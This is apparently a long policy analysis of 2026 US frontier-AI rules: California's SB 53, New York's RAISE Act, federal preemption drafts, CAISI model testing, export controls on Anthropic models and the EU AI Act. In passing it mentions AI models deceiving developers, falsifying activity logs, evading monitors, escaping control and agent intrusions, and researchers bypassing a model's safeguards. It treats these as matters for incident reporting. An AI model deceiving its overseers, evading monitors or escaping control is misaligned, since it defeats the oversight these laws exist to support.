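The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. Its first prominent case concerned Colorado's law, which required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. xAI sued Colorado in April, arguing among other things that the law infringed its freedom of speech. The Justice Department joined on xAI's side and argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

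Colorado's legislature replaced the law in May, before the court had ruled on these arguments. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the replacement, SB 189, as less onerous and friendlier to business. The lawsuit may have contributed to the change, but Colorado politicians had been trying to soften the law since before the executive order. We can infer little about SB 53 from this change, because a duty to prevent discriminatory decisions raises different constitutional questions from a duty to report a stolen model.

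A more relevant xAI lawsuit, filed in December 2025, challenged California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argued that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. That was an early ruling on a different statute, but it suggests that courts will not treat every disclosure requirement for AI companies as suspect. SB 53 should be easier to defend against the trade-secrets argument because it lets developers redact such information.

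No known lawsuit has directly challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The largest developers have little reason to sue. They already publish most of what the laws require, Anthropic supported SB 53, and OpenAI has asked California to strengthen it. A challenger would also have to publicly justify its objection to reporting catastrophes.

### The draft of June 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the first serious offer of federal duties in exchange for preemption of state laws. On 4 June 2026 they released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft, a text for comment not yet introduced as a bill. It ran to 269 pages, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and also covered schools, layoffs and cybersecurity.

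#### What the states would lose

The draft would have overridden, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", in the words Bullock quotes. It defined development as what a developer does with a model before deploying it, including training, testing and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. It would not have overridden general laws or laws on how people use AI systems after release.

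SB 53 covers both work done before a model's release and events after it. The draft would have displaced the law's safety framework duty, because a framework mostly governs testing and decisions before release. California could have argued that the duty to report accidents involving models already on sale survived, because those reports concern events after deployment. But Trahan's office meant the clause to cover the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. It described these laws as "federalized" in a document that Roll Call quoted. The word had no separate meaning in the bill, under which the state laws would have stopped applying and federal duties would have replaced them.

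The clause would probably have displaced other laws too. Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, compared its phrase "specifically regulating" with the wording of older statutes. Congress has sometimes displaced state laws "relating to" a subject, which covers almost anything connected with it. In the federal law on spam email, Congress displaced only laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email, so a court looks mainly at the text of the state law. "Specifically regulating" falls somewhere between the two, and Bullock expected courts to ask what a law does in practice.

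He supported this prediction with a 2012 case about slaughterhouses. Federal law barred states from adding to the rules on how slaughterhouses operate, so California banned the sale of meat from pigs treated in ways it disapproved of. The Supreme Court struck down the sales ban because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. By the same reasoning, a law about chatbots for children might be struck down if companies could obey it only by retraining their models. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly have overridden AB 2013, Colorado's SB 189 and a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material.

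#### What the federal government would gain

Bullock noted that some of the draft's transparency provisions come almost word for word from SB 53. The federal column in the comparison below is based on the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office and on the Future of Privacy Forum.

| Subject | SB 53 | Final RAISE Act | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest developer covered | Anyone who trains a frontier model | Same | Must also have revenue above $50 million |
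| Safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Power to set minimum contents for frameworks | None | DIGIT can make rules | Commerce Department can set minimum quality |
| Transparency report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incidents to report | Mostly those that cause harm, plus dangerous deception | Same | No harm necessary, but deception not listed |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
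| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Reports on risks from internal use | Confidential summaries | Confidential summaries | Confidential reports |
| Independent audit | None | None | Within a year, then every six months |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Safety employees, including those who report lawful but catastrophic dangers | None in the act | Employees and contractors who report breaches of federal AI law |
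| Register of developers | None | Yes | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day |
| Who can sue for penalties | State attorney general | State attorney general | Federal and state attorneys general |

The draft would have closed the largest gap in the state laws' incident reporting by requiring developers to report a stolen model or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI could hardly have argued that the attack on Hugging Face fell outside that definition. But the draft dropped the one category of incident that can reveal a danger while the model still appears to be under control. If a model secretly falsified its logs and its developer caught it before it did anything else, SB 53 might require a report, but the draft might not.

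The audits would also have gone well beyond state law. A licensed auditor, which the draft called an independent verification organisation, would have judged both whether a developer had followed its framework and whether its safeguards were adequate. Under Illinois's law, a developer can pass its audit by following an undemanding framework. However, Bullock found a weakness in the federal draft, which would have punished a developer for refusing to hire an auditor or hand over records but did not clearly require it to fix what the auditor found.

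Whistleblowers in California would have gained little. Contractors would have received protection that SB 53 denies them, but only if they reported a breach of federal AI law. The draft did not protect people who warned of serious but legal dangers. It also lacked SB 53's anonymous internal reporting channel. Trahan's office signalled that it might improve the provisions on audits and whistleblowers.

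The federal draft would have set much heavier penalties for a missing document. A developer that failed to publish its framework for 90 days could have owed $90 million, compared with $1 million in California. The Future of Privacy Forum suggested that the draft might still be less strict, because the state laws do not clearly limit the penalty for a continuing violation to $1 million a day. But a state could exceed the federal maximum only by persuading a court that failing to publish for one day counted as several violations, which seems unlikely.

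#### Was three years a fair price?

On reporting duties alone, the exchange looks good. The federal government would have received nearly all the information that California gets, with stronger powers to question and check it, and state attorneys general could have chosen to receive the incident reports. New York would have lost its faster deadline and its register.

If Congress had passed the draft on 1 January 2027, states could not have regulated the development of AI models until 2030, even to respond to a new danger that the federal duties did not cover. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written. He would have accepted a clause that displaced only state laws on the same subjects as the federal duties.

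The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, labour and civil society groups all opposed the draft. According to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026), Democrats disagreed about whether to compromise or hold out for sweeping regulation, and a leading House Democrat undercut the plan.

### The FRONTIER Act

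Obernolte and Trahan answered some of these objections with a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. They introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI revealed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. The House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

The new preemption clause covers transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier models, independent audits, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause is aimed at. Laws protecting minors, laws on the use of AI, and laws of general application would survive, so California could continue its case against OpenAI. SB 53's protection for whistleblowers would probably survive too, because the clause does not mention whistleblowers. This matters because the new bill dropped the June draft's whistleblower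 section.

The summary describes the clause as barring "new substantive obligations". If "new" meant only obligations that states adopt in future, SB 53 would remain in force. But SB 53 is named as a target, so the sponsors more likely meant any state obligation beyond the federal ones. Congress should define "new" in the text. Otherwise, a developer that misses a state deadline will ask a court to decide what it means.

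#### Stronger duties, with some gaps

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) improves on the June draft in several respects. It adopts New York's 72-hour deadline and restores deception to the list of reportable incidents. Theft of weights or loss of control would still be reportable even if no one was injured. A Commerce Department official could demand further information by regulation. A developer that redacted a public document would have to send that official the full version, which SB 53 does not require. Both small and large frontier developers would face penalties.

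SB 53 requires no internal-use summary from a company that makes no assessment. The FRONTIER Act also closes part of this loophole by requiring a summary of "an" assessment of catastrophic risk at least every three months or on another agreed schedule, which implies that the company must make one. Read literally, though, the bill would let a company that had made five assessments choose which one to summarise.

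Its definition of a large frontier developer depends on spending as well as revenue. Over the previous three years, the developer and its affiliates must have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A start-up that earned $60 million and spent $4 billion would have to publish a framework, although its revenue would be far too low to meet the state definition. A company with annual revenue of $600 million that spent only $300 million on AI would be covered by the state definition but not the federal one. The federal test seems better at identifying companies that build dangerous models before they have many customers.

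The bill is weaker than SB 53 in two respects. First, it penalises false information only in particular filings, such as transparency reports and registration statements, and in a transparency report only if the developer knew the information was false. SB 53's ban can also cover a misleading blog post or interview. Second, officials could raise the thresholds for coverage by regulation but not lower them, although dangerous models are likely to become cheaper to train.

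#### The months between the old duties and the new

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call in June that preemption would turn the existing minimum for state AI law into "a federal ceiling". In July ARI welcomed some of the changes in the FRONTIER Act but complained that preemption would take effect immediately, while the market for independent auditors would take years to develop. Preemption would also have no end date, whereas the June draft limited it to three years.

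The bill's other deadlines strengthen this complaint. If the president signed it on 1 March 2027, officials would have until 28 August to open the channel for incident reports, and existing large developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish a framework under federal law. If the state duties ended immediately, as ARI expects, a developer that lost control of a model in April 2027 might have nowhere to report it. Congress could easily avoid this gap by starting preemption only when the federal duties begin.

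### The House plans of November 2026 and the midterms

House plans that emerged in November 2026 would instead set a federal minimum and let states demand more. The US minimum wage works this way, since employers must pay the federal or state rate, whichever is higher.

Reporting duties are harder to compare than wages. If the federal deadline were 15 days, New York's 72-hour deadline would clearly be stricter. But if the federal definition of an incident, like the June draft's, covered every loss of control and omitted deception, SB 53 would be stronger on deception and weaker on loss of control. A workable act would let courts compare one duty at a time, and would keep any state duty that a developer could obey without breaking federal law.

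Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thought that it might lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. If this Congress ends on 3 January without passing the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. A Democratic majority is more likely to protect state laws than the outgoing one, but Trump could veto any bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house. The RAISE Act will therefore most likely take effect on 1 January as planned.

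### California's own offer to federal regulators

SB 53 already lets California give up some of its control. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements for reporting critical safety incidents are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The federal standard must also be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.

A developer that wants to use this option must tell Cal OES, and from then on it satisfies California's incident-reporting rule by meeting the federal standard. If it breaks the federal standard, it also breaks SB 53, so California's attorney general can still seek a penalty. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the standard no longer qualifies.

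Under this test, Cal OES would have had good reason to refuse the June draft. The draft's definition of an incident was wider than California's on theft and loss of control, but it omitted deception. The FRONTIER Act would meet the test more easily because it covers all four kinds of incident and sets a shorter deadline. If Congress enacted that bill with its preemption clause, however, California's permission would no longer be needed.

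The option covers only incident reports. A developer would still owe California its safety framework, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The option is also of little use at present because Congress has not required developers to report these incidents. The White House has run voluntary security reviews of new models since June 2026, but testing a model before release does not replace reporting later incidents, such as the model's escape.

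### One national standard or several state laws

Jay Obernolte's office defended the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. This argument is not yet strong for frontier safety. Three states have passed closely related laws with the same main definitions, and a company that can train a frontier model has the resources to send a short incident report to more than one office. The burden could grow if twenty more states each added an audit or a different definition.

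A better argument for federal law is that the states lack the capacity to make their own rules work. Bullock cited xAI, which he thought complied with SB 53 by publishing a cursory framework. California has no realistic way to demand a better one. The Commerce Department has decades of experience writing technical rules and could set minimum standards for every developer. Bullock also feared that Illinois's auditors would compete to give companies the least trouble, since the companies choose and pay them. A federal licensing office could revoke the licence of an auditor that approved everything.

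National security strengthens the case for federal action. Federal agencies know what foreign governments are trying to steal and which weapons designs are sensitive, and they could warn all fifty states about a dangerous model. The necessary expertise takes years to build, so Bullock wanted Congress to start before an emergency.

He also cited the events of 12 June 2026 as an example of what happens without a statute. The administration used export controls that day to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. Whether or not the danger justified the order, officials had to improvise with powers that Congress had written for other purposes, and the company had no proper procedure for challenging the order. The FRONTIER Act would require written reasons, a hearing and a time limit for such orders.

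The first argument for state action is that Congress has debated AI for years without passing a comprehensive law, while three states have acted since September 2025. The federal proposals borrow heavily from the states' work. The FRONTIER Act takes its transparency duties from California and its 72-hour deadline and register from New York, and its annual compliance audit closely resembles Illinois's. If the moratorium had passed in 2025, Congress would have had no such laws in force to copy.

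States can also respond sooner than Congress when a law proves too narrow. Within seven months of SB 53 taking effect, the attack on Hugging Face revealed a serious gap in the law's definition of an incident. California can close it in one legislative session. If Congress enacted a flawed definition and barred states from going further, the flaw would remain until Congress acted again. For this reason, Bullock worried that a good framework from 2026 could become permanent and inadequate.

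A single federal regulator would also be a single point of failure. Howard Lutnick, whose department would run the new system, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns, according to Bullock. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general sue developers, but their cases would pause if the US attorney general sued over the same violations. A federal government that wanted to protect a company could therefore delay a strong state case by filing a weak one of its own. State laws with their own penalties would partly protect against that.

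Most of the benefits of federal law do not depend on preemption. Congress could fund experts, license auditors and set minimum standards while leaving SB 53 and the RAISE Act in place. Overlapping reports would cost developers somewhat more, and the best way to reduce that cost is probably to follow California's existing approach to incident reports. A company that meets an equivalent federal rule should not have to file twice, and the state should be able to require its own reports again if the federal rule is later weakened.

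## What reaches the states compared with what reaches federal testers

Cal OES and DIGIT receive documents about frontier models, but neither state's act lets officials examine a model. CAISI examines models, often before public release, but only if the developer agrees or has already published the weights.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards and does not regulate companies. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, and on 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

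Under these agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release and do research with the companies. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, because testing a model trained to refuse requests for malware shows little about whether it could write any. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow classified testing.

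A transparency report contains only the developer's account of its own tests. The great advantage of direct access to the model is that an evaluator can try something the developer never thought of. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product, which the company fixed within one business day.

NIST did not announce how early a developer must hand over a model, which models the agreements cover, or what CAISI may tell other people. The timing matters because a developer could cooperate and still deliver a model only two days before launch, leaving evaluators time for little beyond their standard tests.

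### If a company declines

No federal law penalises a developer for refusing to give CAISI a model. Congress has not given CAISI the power to issue subpoenas, inspect laboratories or impose fines, so a company can stop cooperating at any time. CAISI can test models with downloadable weights without permission, as it did with China's DeepSeek models in 2025, so its access to some Chinese models is more secure than its access to the most powerful American ones.

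CAISI also has little money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months. By November, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and still had no permanent head.

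Two former officials said the administration had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings that embarrass the industry, while others hope the move will bring CAISI more influence and money.

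CAISI has stopped publishing its evaluations, and members of Congress began asking why in August. State officials could previously read those reports like anyone else, but now they would have to rely on federal officials to share the results.

### Mythos and the voluntary order

In April 2026 Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. Federal officials were learning about the model through whatever contacts they could arrange. President Trump had banned federal agencies from working with Anthropic, but CAISI was testing the model's hacking ability anyway, according to a Politico report cited in Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026). Staff of at least three congressional committees had also requested or held briefings with the company. Days later,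 the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was preparing to meet Anthropic's chief executive (Fortune, 2026).

The administration drafted an executive order to make this access more regular. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) described how the White House cancelled the signing ceremony on 21 May with about three hours to go, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning and reportedly passed on the industry's fear that voluntary reviews could become a licensing system. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the cancellation was self-defeating for people who wanted less government interference, because officials would still seek access and would improvise the terms case by case.

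Trump signed the order on 2 June after all. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) tests models' hacking abilities against classified benchmarks, and its director decides which ones are "covered frontier models".
- A developer may ask whether its model qualifies.
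- The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government may choose those partners together.

Frazier and Rozenshtein had discussed a 90-day window when they weighed the drawbacks of the May draft. The order also rules out using this process to require licences for new models. The designation depends on hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing biological viruses would not qualify. A safety framework under SB 53 has to cover both dangers.

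Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) noted that the order was formally voluntary but set up a substantial system for reviewing models before release. Within ten days, the administration had found a more forceful way to intervene.

### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of its next model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, could use either version. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

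Information from Amazon prompted this order. Its researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to show how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that much weaker models could do the same. The company trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. It also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had a strong interest in that verdict, and this is its own summary of it. If that summary is accurate, the government's testers thought well of the original safeguards, whose supposed weakness had led the government to act.

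SB 53 would not have alerted anyone to the problem, because bypassing a model's safeguards is not in itself a critical safety incident and the law does not require developers to report outside researchers' findings.

The legal basis for the order was shaky. Commerce relied on its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence services. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three opinions published from 2009 to 2014, Commerce had concluded that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which it would probably not need if it already had that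 power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. In July a senior Commerce official told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

The power to block access to a model gives its developer a strong reason to share information with the government, although it does not itself let the government demand any. On 26 June, Lutnick let certain partners use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in daily talks and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on releases, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners.

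The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Its conditions included reporting malicious activity to the government, and it kept the option of reimposing the controls, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, lend them technical staff and computing power, and notify them of significant ways to bypass the safeguards.

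This is probably more than any state law would have obtained, but the company had just had its newest models blocked for 18 days, so its cooperation was not voluntary in the ordinary sense. The arrangement also covers only one company, although Anthropic wanted the rules written into "strong regulation" that applied equally to all frontier developers.

### A secret framework and a public accord

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary testing framework the June order called for. It did not release the document, the tests or a starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Outsiders could therefore read what California required developers to disclose to the state,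 but not what developers had agreed to show the federal government.

The White House also wanted to control who else tested American models. In September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let the US review new models before Britain's AI Security Institute received them, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. If the companies comply, the British testers, who have far more money than CAISI, may have less time with each model.

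On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Trump had asked the industry for "tremendous self-policing". ABC News noted that by early November the administration had not explained how it would check that the companies were keeping their commitments.

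*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 6 December the six companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. If they follow through, audits will begin years before California's abandoned deadline of 2030 and a year before Illinois requires them. But a company that later dismissed its auditor would face no penalty for breaking the accord.

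### Who receives what

The table covers the main kinds of information that American governments receive about frontier models.

| Information | Who receives it | Does US law compel it? | Is there evidence that it arrived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks and transparency reports | Everyone | Yes, in California and soon New York | Yes, though a watchdog alleges that some are missing or incomplete |
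| Access to models for testing | CAISI and other federal agencies | No | Yes: more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| Notices of incidents | Cal OES, soon DIGIT; federal officials by agreement | Yes for the states, but only for a narrow class of incidents | No report under SB 53 is publicly known |
| Internal-use summaries | Cal OES, soon DIGIT | Yes, if the developer has assessed the risk | Cal OES has published no count |
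| Answers to follow-up questions | Federal testers by agreement; state attorneys general by subpoena; DIGIT if it makes a rule | Only through a subpoena, a lawsuit or a future DIGIT rule | In part: OpenAI told California of more than 80 losses of control but allegedly withheld details |

Developers have voluntarily given federal testers models to test, and these are the only confidential disclosures with a published total. Nobody outside government can yet show that California's legal duties have produced any confidential information. This doesn't prove that the state duties have failed, because Cal OES may hold many summaries that it cannot discuss.

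Incident reports and model tests also each provide information that the other lacks. Suppose that a developer catches a model falsifying its activity logs in March, retrains it and gives it to CAISI in May. Evaluators can measure how well the May version hacks, but they may never learn that the earlier version falsified its logs. Cal OES would learn about the problem from an incident report, but somebody would have to test the model to find out whether retraining had fixed it.

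Neither kind of information prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had a testing agreement with CAISI, but the danger came from how the company ran its own experiment. An evaluator who found the same model highly capable at hacking would not have known that OpenAI's test environment had a security hole.

### The federal reporting order of 2023

The federal government legally required disclosure about frontier models almost two years before SB 53. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from companies about industries important to national defence. A company that wilfully withholds such information can face a fine or up to a year in prison.

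The order applied to companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a model using more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. They had to tell the Commerce Department about:

- their training plans, and how they protected the work from theft
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them
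- the results of tests in which people deliberately tried to make the model do dangerous things

Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. These rules went further than SB 53 in some ways, because they gave officials notice of a model before training began and required actual test results, while SB 53 requires only summaries. They did not require any disclosure to the public.

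The White House announced in January 2024 that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel these reports. Commerce ran a trial survey of developers and in September 2024 proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly filings. It never published the companies' responses, and it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* describes the revocation as a sign that Trump wanted lighter regulation.

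The order is an exception to the claim about state legislatures, but a fragile one. It relied on a stretched reading of an old defence production law, which critics doubted Congress had meant to cover routine safety reports from software companies. It also lasted only until the president who signed it left office, whereas no California governor can repeal SB 53 alone.

### The European Union's AI Act

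The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, eight weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. The Act normally classes a model as having systemic risk starting at a tenth of the American computing threshold. A company that offers such a model in the EU must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

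The EU's AI Act combines powers that the United States divides between state offices and CAISI. The Commission's AI Office can require technical documents and further information, evaluate a model itself, and demand access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a company that refuses, and a rich company's fine would be far larger than under SB 53. Under the act's timetable, these enforcement powers began in August 2026, and developers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

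Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a code of practice, which requires them to send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. Signatories have between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its kind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, but both must still comply with the act.

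On paper, then, the EU has a stronger claim than California to have made disclosure binding, and its law covers American companies that sell there. It is harder to tell what information the EU's AI Office has received. In July 2026 Arnold and Llerena still wrote that the office would receive useful information "soon", and it keeps most of what companies send it confidential. American officials have no automatic right to any of it. Article 78(5) of the act lets the Commission and EU countries share confidential information with governments that have signed a confidentiality agreement, and Arnold and Llerena urged the United States to use this provision.

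The claim about state legislatures is correct for general duties now in force in the United States. The conditions in Commerce's letters to Anthropic may bind that company, but they are not a rule for the industry.

### Could state reports help federal testers?

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, wants the federal government to see the results of developers' own evaluations early and in a structured form. AEI's *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game* calls the difficulty "fundamentally an information problem". Large developers already have to send California an internal-use summary, which contains roughly this kind of information.

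CAISI could use a summary to decide what to test. Suppose that a developer begins using a model internally in January 2027 and discovers in February that it can evade one of the company's monitors. The developer files its summary with New York on 31 March and plans to give the model to trusted partners on 20 April. If it gives federal testers the full 30 days, they start work on 21 March. If DIGIT forwards the summary at once, they have almost three weeks to investigate the evasion. If DIGIT had agreed to summaries every six months, this one might not arrive until the end of June.

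New York is the better route because DIGIT is free to share these summaries and Cal OES probably is not. Mintz's *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push* describes a federal centre that could receive them. It would share information about AI threats and link CAISI with the National Cyber Director. The White House planned the centre mainly to protect critical infrastructure, so it would suit a report about hacking better than one about a model that deceives its developer.

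Transparency reports arrive too late to guide testing before release, but they could be compared with the results of that testing. If a developer reported that its model gave novices no meaningful help with a dangerous virus and CAISI had found the opposite, California's attorney general would have good reason to investigate whether the developer had made a false statement. But the June order subjects federal access to nondisclosure requirements, so a state may never learn of the contradiction.

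Arnold and Llerena make a strong economic argument for sharing. Once a company has written a report, most of the work is done, and keeping the report in one state office wastes much of that effort. They also recognised that companies need clear rules on confidentiality. The export controls made this concern more pressing, because a developer now knows that federal officials may respond to evidence of hacking ability by cutting off its customers. Its lawyers will read each draft summary with that in mind. Arnold and Llerena suggested letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that those that look hardest for problems are not penalised. That would encourage candour, but testers would not know which model to examine. A better safeguard might be to let CAISI use the summaries to design tests while barring other officials from using them as grounds for an export order, though only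 Congress could make that bar reliable.

### New disclosures or existing practice?

The state laws largely turned existing practice into a legal duty, as Anthropic expected when it supported SB 53. The laws also had little to do with the best-known disclosures of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta announced their agents' intrusions although SB 53 apparently did not require them to, and CAISI got the models it tested by asking for them.

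The leading companies did publish fuller safety frameworks, but it is hard to credit California with all of the improvement because the European duties came at almost the same time. OpenAI's promise to present framework changes to the board of its Irish subsidiary suggests that the company also had European regulators in mind.

The clearest addition is the internal-use summary, because developers had no established practice of regularly sending a state their assessments of unreleased models. This is the largest change the laws made on paper, but it is the hardest to confirm because the public knows least about these summaries.

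A duty can matter even if a company would have done the same thing anyway, because companies change their minds, as Zhu's comparison of their revised policies showed. Under SB 53, a large developer can still weaken its framework, but it cannot lawfully take the whole document down. CAISI had no duty to publish its evaluations, so Congress could only ask why when it stopped.
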